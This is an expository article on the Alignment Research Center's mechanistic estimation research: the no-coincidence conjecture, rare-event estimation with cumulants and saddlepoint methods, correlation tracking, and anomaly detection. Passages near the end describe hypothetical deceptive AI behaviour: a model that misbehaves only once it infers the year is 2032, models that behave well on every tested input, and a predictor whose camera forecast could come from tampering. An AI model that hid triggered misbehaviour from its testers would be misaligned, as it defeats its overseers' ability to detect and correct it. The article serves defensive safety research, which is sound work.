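If the estimator is given the secret seed as an argument, it can run G once, confirm that the output is y, and raise its estimate to about 2⁻ⁿ. The result doesn't rule out small absolute errors, since sampling can detect any bias of a few percent with a few thousand runs. It also doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because that principle gives the estimator an explanation and requires it only to be as accurate as sampling.

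Obfuscation creates a similar obstacle to finding proofs. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles circuits so that no efficient program can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that compute the same function. Suppose a circuit C always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues sketch why nobody could efficiently prove this from the scrambled version:

1. Let g be a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert, and let C′ be a copy of C that outputs 0 on input z if g maps 0 followed by z to all zeros.
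2. If the string that g maps to all zeros starts with 1, C′ never outputs 0. It then computes the same function as C, so the scrambled versions look alike.
3. If that string starts with 0, C′ outputs 0 on exactly one input. But nobody can efficiently tell which case holds.
4. The scrambled C therefore looks just like a scrambled circuit that outputs 0 on one input. A method that found proofs for the first would also have to find them for the second, where the statement is false.

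Having the original circuit and a record of how it was scrambled would remove the obstacle. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to get comparable information about neural networks by watching their training.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

In these examples a short argument exists, even if it is hard to find. ARC suspects that surprising mathematical facts in general have such arguments. As the mathematician Timothy Gowers has informally put it, if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

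In 1853, Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic argument for this pattern. As of 2025, the only known proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate has a different output for each input. The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

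- for every circuit with the property, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation at all

In a random rearrangement of all the strings, each of the 2²ⁿ such inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing a forbidden output, so the property holds with probability about e^(−2ⁿ), which is already around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, do have the property, but their structure explains it.

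The calculation assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random rearrangements. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues use a related assumption to design an obfuscator that makes many small changes to a circuit while preserving its function. Scrambling the bit-flipping circuit this way would not refute the conjecture, because a list of the changes in reverse order would be a short explanation.

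ARC arrived at this version after simpler ones failed. The first was about ordinary circuits that always output 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit are nearly always constant, so this property is unsurprising, and V could check it by sampling. Another version, about counting triangles in random graphs, turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason, as described in a reply to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

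#### Why 99% and not 100%

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that short proofs always exist for problems like circuit equivalence. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. The reason is that deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-hard. Given any ordinary circuit C, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone when C outputs 1 and flips them when C outputs 0. This reversible circuit has the property exactly when C never outputs 1. (The post's footnote mistakenly says that it has the property when C can output 1.)

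The 1% allowance lets V accept circuits that have suspicious structure but lack the property. Suppose a circuit passes its first n bits through unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part matter, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V can accept every circuit of this kind, including the majority that lack the property.

#### Progress since 2025

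Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. In these versions, V wrongly accepts an arbitrarily small share of the random circuits without the property, though its running time may grow exponentially as that share shrinks. The post leans toward the view that the conjecture is false. Dunbar and Aaronson contributed the version for neural networks described earlier.

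The conjecture seems unlikely to be proved or disproved soon. A disproof would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, which would settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the conjecture is true, the Alignment Research Center expects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance. Someone might still find a specific V that seems to work.

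ARC has said that its research agenda depends partly on the conjecture, but when ARC published the conjecture, it had not worked on it directly for some time. ARC's more recent essay, *A Mike's-Eye View*, says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and supply it to an estimator, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

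## Estimating rare events from a few cumulants

Sampling is weakest on rare events, so a cumulant-based estimator could improve on it most there. But rare events are also a harder test than averages, because a small absolute error isn't enough. If an event has probability one in a thousand, an estimate of one in a million is off by less than 0.001 but is useless because it is too low by a factor of 1,000.

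The sum S of ten independent exponential variables, each with mean 1, is a convenient example because its exact distribution is known. S could be the total lifetime, in years, of ten light bulbs used one after another, each lasting a year on average. S has mean 10 and variance 10. The probability that S exceeds 25, which is 4.74 standard deviations above the mean, is 2.2 in 10,000.

### What a few moments guarantee

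Chebyshev's inequality states that a variable with variance σ² differs from its mean by a or more with probability at most σ²/a². Cantelli's inequality covers one side only, and bounds the probability of exceeding the mean by a or more at

σ²/(σ² + a²).

To prove Cantelli's bound, take any u ≥ 0. Whenever X exceeds its mean by at least a, the square (X − E[X] + u)² is at least (a + u)². The average of this square is σ² + u², so the event has probability at most (σ² + u²)/(a + u)². Choosing u = σ²/a minimizes this and gives the bound.

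For the ten exponentials a is 15, so Chebyshev gives 4.4% and Cantelli 4.3%. Cantelli's bound is the best possible using only the mean and variance, because a variable that equals 25 with probability 4.3% and 9.33 otherwise also has mean 10 and variance 10. A variable that equals 6.84 or 13.16 with equal probability has the same mean and variance but never reaches 25. The mean and variance therefore allow any probability of reaching 25 from 0 to 4.3%.

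Higher moments narrow the range slowly. The best upper bound from the first four moments is 0.56%, which is 25 times the true value, and the lower bound is still 0. In fact, a variable with three possible values, the largest about 18.3, matches the first five moments of S exactly.

A point estimate therefore needs an assumption about everything the summary leaves out. Assuming S is Gaussian gives 1.05 in a million, about 210 times too low.

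### Gram–Charlier and Edgeworth series

The Gram–Charlier series corrects a Gaussian using higher cumulants. Let X be S shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The series multiplies the standard normal density g(x) by a sum of Hermite polynomials:

g(x)[1 + κ₃He₃(x)/3! + κ₄He₄(x)/4! + …].

Here κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of X. The third is also called the skewness. In general, the coefficient of Heₖ is the average of Heₖ(X), divided by k!. Integrating from x upwards lowers the order of each polynomial by one, so the probability of exceeding x is about

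1 − Φ(x) + g(x)[κ₃He₂(x)/6 + κ₄He₃(x)/24 + …].

The Edgeworth series contains the same terms but groups them by size. If X is a standardised sum of m independent copies of a variable, κ₃ shrinks as 1/√m, while κ₄ and κ₃² both shrink as 1/m. The Edgeworth series therefore adds κ₃²He₅(x)/72 in the same step as the κ₄ term, whereas the Gram–Charlier series doesn't include it until the sixth Hermite polynomial.

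For the ten exponentials, κ₃ is 0.632 and κ₄ is 0.6. At x = 4.74, the skewness term raises the estimate from 1.05 to 13 in a million. Adding the κ₄ term gives the Gram–Charlier estimate, 25 in a million, and then adding the κ₃² term gives the Edgeworth estimate, 65 in a million. This last correction is the largest of the three, so the series is still far from converging.

The diagram formula for neural networks produces the same terms when the activation function is a threshold, which outputs 1 above x and 0 below it. The κ₃² term, for example, comes from a cluster of six dots divided into two blocks of three.

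### The saddlepoint approximation

The saddlepoint approximation uses a Gaussian only near its centre. It multiplies the probability of each value s by a factor proportional to eᵗˢ, choosing t so that the reweighted distribution has mean 25. A Gaussian approximates the reweighted distribution well near 25, and the method then undoes the reweighting.

This requires the whole cumulant generating function, Λ(t) = log E[eᵗˢ], whose power series contains every cumulant of S. For a single exponential variable, the average of eᵗˣ is 1/(1 − t) when t < 1, so Λ(t) = −10 ln(1 − t). One common version, the Lugannani–Rice formula, works like this:

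1. Solve Λ′(t) = 25. Here 10/(1 − t) = 25, so t = 0.6.
2. Compute w = √(2(25t − Λ(t))) = √(2(15 − 9.163)) = 3.417.
3. Compute u = t√Λ″(t) = 0.6√62.5 = 4.743.
4. Estimate the probability as 1 − Φ(w) + g(w)(1/u − 1/w).

The result is 2.216 in 10,000, while the exact value is 2.215.

An estimator that tracks a few cumulants doesn't have Λ, but it can use the first few terms of the power series. With four cumulants this gives 1.6 in 10,000, which is much closer to the true value than the Edgeworth estimate from the same cumulants.

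| Method | Cumulants used | Estimate (per million) | Estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2 | 1.05 | 0.005 |
| Edgeworth, skewness only | 3 | 12.8 | 0.06 |
| Gram–Charlier | 4 | 24.8 | 0.11 |
| Edgeworth | 4 | 65.3 | 0.29 |
| Saddlepoint, truncated Λ | 4 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Saddlepoint | all | 221.6 | 1.00 |

The truncated saddlepoint method won't always do this well. No distribution has only four non-zero cumulants. Estimating an upper tail also requires a positive solution in step 1, and if the fourth cumulant is negative, there is none once the threshold is high enough.

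### Why small errors become large ratios

The Gaussian estimate of the probability that S exceeds 12 is 26.4%, and the true value is 24.2%, so the estimate is off by a factor of 1.09. For the probability that S exceeds 25, the absolute error is about a hundred times smaller, but the estimate is off by a factor of 210. Adding the skewness term brings the estimate at 12 to 24.3% but barely improves the estimate at 25.

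Each correction is a polynomial multiplied by g(x), which falls as e^(−x²/2). The true tail of S falls only about as fast as e⁻ˢ, so any fixed number of corrections gives too small an estimate far enough into the tail. The ratio of the skewness correction to the Gaussian tail grows roughly as κ₃x³/6, and at x = 4.74 the correction is about 11 times the Gaussian estimate. In the lower tail, the same formula gives a probability of −0.3% that S is below 1, while the true probability is about one in ten million.

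In a sum of exponentials, the same process produces both typical and extreme values. Estimates from a few cumulants are worse when a separate mechanism causes the rare event. Let X be a standard normal variable, except that with probability one in a million a separate mechanism sets it to 6. This raises the probability that X exceeds 5.5 from 0.019 in a million to 1.02 in a million, more than 50-fold. But it changes the variance by only 0.000035, the third cumulant by 0.0002 and the fourth by 0.001. These changes raise the Edgeworth estimate of the probability by only about 4%.

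ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the same problem in learned summaries of a network's activity. A "lethality" feature might help predict whether an AI system will do something catastrophic, but be almost useless for modelling its behaviour on typical inputs. A summary chosen for its average fit could therefore leave the feature out. ARC wants a measure of fit that is more sensitive to such features, but considers how to define one a major open question.

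### Rare outputs of random networks

In May 2026 Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events in random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so a neuron's average output is the probability that its input exceeds 3. This probability varies greatly between neurons because their mean inputs differ. According to the theory of random weights, the input to a typical neuron at that depth has a mean of about 1.1 or −1.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.9. The threshold is then roughly two standard deviations above the mean if the mean is positive, and four and a half if it is negative.

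They ran the factorized algorithm with K = 3 and compared it with four baselines, the first three of which had a similar computing budget:

- Monte Carlo sampling, with N = 5,695 runs.
- Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation, which estimates the mean and variance of the threshold function's input and then assumes that it is Gaussian.
- Sampling with cumulant extrapolation, which also estimates the third cumulant and uses the same Hermite-based final step as cumulant propagation.
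- Always guessing zero, which has a relative error of exactly 100%.

The relative error is the root mean squared error divided by the root mean squared probability, computed separately for each group of results with similar true probabilities. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities of about 1.8 in a million, 100 times lower than 1/N. For a small probability p, sampling has a relative error of about 1/√(Np), which is 1,000% at this point, and reducing it to 30% would take about 6 million runs. Once p is below 1/N, sampling is worse than guessing zero, because it usually returns zero anyway and greatly overestimates p when it finds a positive case.

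For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant propagation was the most accurate method, followed by cumulant extrapolation, Gaussian extrapolation, always estimating zero, and plain sampling. Gaussian extrapolation did about as well when its mean and variance came from cumulant propagation instead of sampling, so most of its error comes from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Cumulant extrapolation differs from cumulant propagation mainly in how it obtains the cumulants, so its larger error suggests that propagating them through the network is more accurate than estimating them from a few thousand runs.

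Cumulant propagation performed best until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, or around 2 in 100 million. At low enough probabilities, none of the methods did significantly better than guessing zero. The networks were also random, so the test did not include the kind of separate mechanism that training might create.

### Earlier tests on language models

ARC had first tried to estimate rare events in trained networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a model's top prediction would be a particular token, such as a word or part of one. The inputs came from eight simple distributions with independent tokens, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters. For each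 distribution and model, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 model runs per target token, too few to see most of these events even once.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution chosen to make the event more common, then weights each result to correct for the change. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to find which tokens make the target more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

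The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the activity just before the last matrix multiplication into two uncorrelated parts and, using the presumption of independence, treats them as independent. It then combines the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,000 runs yield about 4 billion synthetic cases. Sorting lets it count how many of these produce the target token without listing them all.

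Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the Gaussian method, which was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Of the two importance-sampling methods, adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) explains that QLD grew out of attempts to model the scores as Gaussian. A Gaussian fitted to typical values did not capture the tails, and the useful part turned out to be the division into two pieces.

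Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. This is infeasible in Wu and Hilton's example, where the model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, but treating the output as random still gives a sensible probability. ARC therefore kept looking for methods that analyse the model's internals. Hilton says ARC went back to simpler random networks because a trained model contains a lot of structure, and a mechanistic estimator would have to find all of it.

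#### A second look at the ranking

The ranking depends partly on the loss function. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4. The loss is infinite when q is 0, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which would not be available to someone estimating a real rare event.

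*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and needs no fitted curve. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest events. QLD's two parts are uncorrelated but need not be independent.

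Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that reaches the rare event in stages. At each stage, it keeps the sampled activations that come closest to producing the target token and makes varied copies of them. The product of the fractions kept estimates the event's probability. When the loss penalized over- and underestimates about equally, this method did better than QLD on the one- and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The staged method samples from an assumed distribution of activations, and in tuning, a Gaussian typically had about five times the loss of a heavier-tailed distribution.

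Even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest events. They come from about 4.3 billion runs, so an event with probability one in a billion should occur about four times, and Parulekar and Liu put the resulting standard error at 48%.

Other recent work still uses sampling but considers whole responses instead of single tokens. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that alters a model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then reweights the results. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and shifts the sampling budget towards more informative partial responses as the model generates them.

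### Multiplying rare conditions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do much better than sampling by finding structure inside the model. It gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each has probability one in a million and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and observing one directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs. According to ARC, estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about 3 million runs, which is enough for a rough answer. Estimating each probability to within 10% would take about 100 million runs.

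Hilton describes how this might help with a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers may never write a fake document convincing enough to trigger the bad behaviour. But suppose three neurons each check a different detail, such as the president's name, and the model misbehaves when all three are active. An estimator that takes this arrangement into account can assign the behaviour a positive probability without anyone finding an input that causes it. Developers could then train the model to reduce the estimate.

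However, the multiplication is very sensitive to correlations. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three of ARC's conditions together. Each condition's probability rises by only 0.1%, but the true probability of a catastrophe is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Three million runs would have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input.

An essay by a former ARC researcher, also called *Low Probability Estimation*, argues that correlations like this often come from the world, not the model. Its example is an AI that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, the probability of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹², but rude prompts may well tend to be untrue too. Analysing the model's weights can't reveal that tendency unless training left a trace of it there.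 According to the essay, ARC accepts this limit and aims only to know as much about such correlations as the model does. The former researcher finds that position reasonable but could not work out precisely what it means for a model to "know" a probability. The essay also calls Wu and Hilton's experiments a negative result for ARC's methods. It does not discuss the later tests in which cumulant propagation beat sampling on random networks, though those networks had no learned correlations to miss.

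## Choosing which correlations to track

One overlooked correlation can ruin an estimate, but tracking all of them takes too long. A circuit with a million nodes has about 500 billion pairs of nodes, and far more groups of three. Most of these correlations have no effect on the answer, so an estimator can save a great deal of work by using a supplied list or a built-in rule to choose which ones to track.

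### Arguments as lists

Christiano and colleagues' Algorithm 1 takes a list of groups of nodes, computes cumulants only for those groups, and sets all other cumulants to zero. Their sparse covariance propagation does the same for pairs of nodes, using the usual covariance rules. A node can be paired with itself to track its variance. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus the length of the list. With a list of two million pairs, the million-node circuit takes a few million steps instead of hundreds of billions.

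The earlier circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) has six nodes and therefore 21 possible pairs, counting each node's pair with itself. Call the two factors a and b. Three pairs are enough to get the correct mean of 1:

- (z₂, z₂), which has covariance 1 because z₂ is a standard normal input
- (a, z₂), whose covariance comes from the first pair
- (a, b), whose covariance comes from the second

If any of the three is missing, the estimate falls back to 0.

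The estimator merges arguments by taking the union of their lists, so order and repetition make no difference. Two arguments can change the estimate together even if neither does alone. For example, if one list contains (a, b) and (a, z₂) and another contains (z₂, z₂), each list gives an estimate of 0, but their union gives 1.

### Pairs that make the estimate worse

A circuit that computes z₁² + z₂² − z₃² has a true mean of 1. Each square contributes to the estimate only if the list includes that input's variance.

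| Variances on the list | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| z₁ | 1 | 0 |
| z₁ and z₂ | 2 | 1 |
| z₃ | −1 | 2 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

Adding z₁ to the empty list corrects the estimate, and then adding z₂ makes it wrong again. The covariances behind these estimates are all correct because the estimator computes them itself, so a list can cause an error only by leaving something out.

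An adversary can bias the estimate by choosing which variances to track. Suppose a circuit adds up 300 squares, each with mean 1, and that 100 have coefficient 2 and 200 have coefficient −1, so the true mean is 0. An adversary who can list only 30 variances can push the estimate to 60 by choosing terms with coefficient 2.

Letting an opponent reply doesn't solve the problem. If two people take turns, one adding terms worth 2 and the other adding terms worth −1, the estimate after 100 turns each is 200 − 100 = 100. Christiano and colleagues describe an infinite sum with the same imbalance, whose true value is finite but whose estimate grows without limit as the debate continues. They also construct a quantity that always lies between −1 and 1, for which new arguments can keep swinging the estimate between nearly −1 and nearly 1 forever.

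They conclude that anyone using arguments from an untrusted source needs to consider how that source selected them, which a heuristic estimator cannot do by itself. To them, the problem seems limited to badly behaved quantities. If it turned out to affect quantities in general, they say, it would call their whole project into question.

One defence is to choose the list at random. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* says that a mechanistic estimator may use randomness to decide what to examine. With 30 random terms from the 300 squares, the estimator would add up those 30 and leave the others at zero, whereas sampling would multiply the total by ten. The unscaled total is typically within about 7 of the true mean, compared with the adversary's error of 60. But a random list is unlikely to include a rare correlation that matters.

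### Deduction and projection

An estimator can simplify its description of the state by setting unlisted covariances to zero or by using a projection step. In covariance propagation, Wu describes a projection step that replaces each exact result with the closest Gaussian. Without it, the description could grow exponentially. Wu's deduction–projection estimators follow the same pattern but can use other simple families, such as mixtures of Gaussians or low-degree polynomials.

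Wu used such an estimator to train a small recurrent network on a toy task. Accuracy changes only in jumps as the weights change, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot improve it directly. The deduction–projection estimate of accuracy changes smoothly, and training on it often gave higher accuracy than training on cross-entropy, a standard loss function.

The projection step discards information. The usefulness of the result depends on whether that information would have affected the final answer, so the closest match to the current state is not always the most useful one.

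### Mechanistic L² sketching

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (May 2026) describes a projection that takes this into account. It applies to functions of a random input x that are products of k random factors:

M(x) = F(c₁, x) F(c₂, x) … F(cₖ, x).

Here F is a fixed, simple function, and c₁, …, cₖ are independent random draws that the estimator has access to. The task is to estimate the average of M over x. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time. Let g be the product of the factors so far, and f the product of the remaining factors. The final answer is the average of f(x)g(x), so the goal is to replace g with a simpler function, or sketch, that gives nearly the same average when multiplied by f.

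To choose the sketch, the estimator treats f as random, since it knows the distribution of the remaining factors. It uses the kernel

K(x, y) = average of f(x)f(y) over random f.

The eigenfunctions of K are mutually uncorrelated patterns, and any g is a weighted sum of them. A pattern's eigenvalue is the mean square, over random f, of the average of f times that pattern, so it measures how strongly the rest of the computation tends to respond to the pattern. The sketch keeps the terms of g whose patterns have the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest.

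The resulting mean squared error is at most the largest dropped eigenvalue times the mean square of g. The eigenvalues add up to the mean square of f, so if the sketch keeps r patterns, the largest dropped eigenvalue is at most 1/(r + 1) of that total. The error bound therefore shrinks about as fast as the error of sampling with r runs, and the true error shrinks faster if a few patterns account for most of the total.

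### Random halfspaces

In ARC's first example, each cᵢ is a random direction in n dimensions, and F is 1 if cᵢ · x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Each cᵢ thus defines a halfspace, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The average of M is the probability that x lies in all k halfspaces, or equivalently that all k neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active.

If j halfspaces remain and the angle between x and y is θ, the kernel is (1/2 − θ/2π)ʲ. Since it depends only on the angle, its eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials in the direction of x, and harmonics of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. In 100 dimensions there are 100 harmonics of degree 1 and 5,049 of degree 2, so each degree-2 harmonic accounts for at most 1/5,049 of the sum of the eigenvalues. This limit is even smaller for higher degrees, which have more harmonics, so the sketch keeps polynomials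 of low degree.

To see what this keeps, let x be standard normal and let uᵢ be its component along the direction of halfspace i. The Hermite expansion of the first factor is

0.5 + 0.399u₁ − 0.066He₃(u₁) + …

A degree-1 sketch keeps only 0.5 + 0.399u₁. Multiplying this by the second factor and simplifying again gives

0.25 + 0.159ρ + 0.199(u₁ + u₂),

where ρ is the correlation between u₁ and u₂. The terms without u₁ or u₂ are the estimated probability that x lies in both halfspaces. The exact probability is 0.25 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, which differs only by about 0.027ρ³.

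The simplification also drops a degree-2 term, 0.159(u₁u₂ − ρ). This causes no error if only one halfspace remains. The term has the same value at x and −x, and a halfspace contains exactly one of those two points, so the term's average over the halfspace equals its overall average, which is zero. Its average over the intersection of two remaining halfspaces can be nonzero, so dropping it can cause error once there is a fourth halfspace. The table gives the results when every pair of directions has correlation 0.1.

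| Halfspaces | Independence | Degree-1 sketch | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2500 | 0.2659 | 0.2659 |
| 3 | 0.1250 | 0.1489 | 0.1489 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0866 | 0.0871 |

For four halfspaces, the sketch's estimate is 0.5% too low and the independence estimate is 28% too low. An estimate from a thousand random samples would typically be off by about 10%. In 100 dimensions, the sketch consists of 101 numbers.

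To compete with 1/ε² samples, ARC keeps all polynomials up to the largest degree d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². Fitting the best polynomial by ordinary linear regression would take about 1/ε⁴ operations per halfspace, which is too slow. Using Hermite polynomials reduces this to about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with n/ε² for sampling.

### Random 3-SAT and permanents

The same method can estimate the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, and so the number that do. Each factor is a clause with three random literals, and it equals 1 if the assignment makes at least one of them true. Treating the k clauses as independent gives an estimated share of (7/8)ᵏ. If two assignments x and y agree on a share s of the variables, a random clause is true for both with probability 3/4 + s³/8. The kernel is this probability raised to the number of remaining clauses, so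 it depends only on how many variables agree. Its eigenfunctions are parities, and parities of the same number of variables have the same eigenvalue. The sketch therefore keeps all parities of some sizes and drops all parities of the others.

ARC reports that its methods for halfspaces and 3-SAT roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors. It also has a second 3-SAT algorithm, which is based on simulating random walks and extends to other products of functions that each have only a few non-zero coefficients when written as sums of parities. An adversary may choose the sizes of those coefficients, as long as their signs are random.

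ARC's method for the permanent of a random n × n matrix of 0s and 1s is less developed. Here x is a random permutation, each factor is the entry in the column that x assigns to one row, and the average of the product is the permanent divided by n!. The problem has some symmetry, but not quite the kind that ARC's general framework for halfspaces and 3-SAT requires.

For matrices of +1s and −1s, ARC calls the problem trivial because the products for different permutations are uncorrelated. If n = 10, guessing 0 for the average product has a mean squared error of 1/10!, or about one in 3.6 million. Sampling would need all 3.6 million or so permutations to match that. With 0s and 1s, two permutations that share an entry give positively correlated products. At n = 10, sampling then becomes more accurate than the best constant guess, 2⁻ⁿ, after only about 600 permutations, so an estimator has to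 track some of those correlations to match sampling's accuracy.

### Comparing the rules

The simplest rule is to keep every cumulant up to order K, which requires no knowledge of the particular computation. This works when higher-order cumulants are smaller, as in wide random networks. ARC does not expect it to work even for a two-layer network if the second layer's weights can be arbitrary. Those weights could make the low-degree parts of the neurons' outputs cancel, so that the high-order cumulants are the largest.

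An estimator that chooses cumulants by size can keep a large high-order one, but it first needs a way to predict sizes with little computation. A cumulant's size also may not match its effect on the estimate. In (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the variances of z₁ and z₂ are equal, but only the variance of z₂ affects the mean. Many small cumulants can also have a large combined effect. If 1,000 variables each have variance 1 and every pair has covariance 0.01, their sum has variance 10,990, but dropping the covariances gives 1,000.

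L² sketching selects correlations by their effect on the final answer, which is the right criterion, but it needs a distribution over the rest of the computation. So far it has worked only where that distribution is highly symmetric. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for halfspaces whose directions come from an arbitrary normal distribution, or for halfspaces chosen by a learning algorithm. For one fixed computation, the kernel's only eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue is f itself. Tracking f alone would give the exact answer, but finding f requires multiplying out all the remaining factors, which is as hard as the original problem.

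Outside advice can identify a single important correlation of any order while adding almost no running time. However, someone has to find that correlation first, and a selective list can be misleading. ARC suggests combining advice with a fixed rule. For example, an estimator could track all covariances by default and use advice to add a few important third-order correlations. If there isn't enough time to track every covariance, it could use advice to choose which ones to keep.

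## Tracked correlations as an explanation of a trained model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes that if an estimator predicts a computation's behaviour correctly only when it tracks certain correlations, those correlations explain the behaviour. For example, the three pairs that correct the estimate for (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) show that both factors contain z₂.

A list of tracked correlations can give the right number and still be an incomplete explanation. For z₁² + z₂² − z₃², listing only the variance of z₁ gives the true mean of 1 because the two missing terms happen to cancel. If the coefficient of z₂² changes from 1 to 3, the true mean becomes 3, but the list still gives 1. The matching sampling principle guards against such coincidences by measuring error over many contexts.

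### Weighing accuracy against length

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss. Such an estimate can be very crude. For example, if a model has to choose among ten numbers, one can estimate its accuracy at 10% before analysing it.

For practical purposes, ARC compares the squared error of these estimates with that of sampling that uses the same amount of compute. To decide whether it fully understands a model, it uses surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits, with an event of probability p carrying log₂(1/p) bits. The total includes the surprise in any checks the explanation relies on, plus the surprise that remains about the model's behaviour once the explanation is given.

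The earlier pair of parity circuits, which multiply the same ten signs in opposite orders, shows why both parts matter. The final output is 1 on all 1,024 inputs, although under the presumption of independence each output has an even chance of being 1. The 50 bits in the last row are illustrative.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
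| Check every input | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Both halves multiply the same ten signs | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Checking every input gives a perfect estimate but explains nothing, since each check is as surprising as the output it accounts for. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. For example, if training amounted to picking the best of a million random networks, the selection would use about 20 bits.

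### Why samples do not count as reasons

Sampling can show that a behaviour has some cause without identifying it. A mechanistic estimator never relies on unseen cases resembling sampled ones, and Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies this rule to the parts of a network too. Even if two neurons were correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator has to derive any general correlation from the weights. ARC is this strict because it worries about deceptive models, which could behave well on every input that testers try. Winer describes the aim as breaking a model into simple pieces that cannot conspire with one another.

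### Flagging an output that arises for a different reason

ARC first wanted explanations for a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model has worked out internally when its output doesn't reveal it. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* imagines a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC's proposal for telling the two apart is mechanistic anomaly detection:

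1. Collect trusted inputs, on which the diamond appears on camera only because it is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts that picture on those inputs.
3. When the model predicts the same picture on a new input, check whether the explanation still applies, and flag the input if it doesn't.

A smaller example in the same post uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors are 50 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider that triggers the first reaches the second 200 steps later. On trusted inputs, a single glider has triggered both sensors whenever they fire with that delay. The detector should flag an input on which two separate gliders happen to produce the same timing.

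For example, suppose a shared glider crosses both sensors on 10% of inputs. On the rest, each sensor has an independent 1% chance of firing because of a stray glider. Each sensor then fires 10.9% of the time, so the presumption of independence gives a 1.2% chance that both fire, but the true chance is 10%. Each sensor has a covariance of 0.0891 with the shared glider, whose variance is 0.09. Tracking these covariances adds 0.0891²/0.09 = 0.088 to the estimate, which brings it to 10%, so the shared glider explains the correlation.

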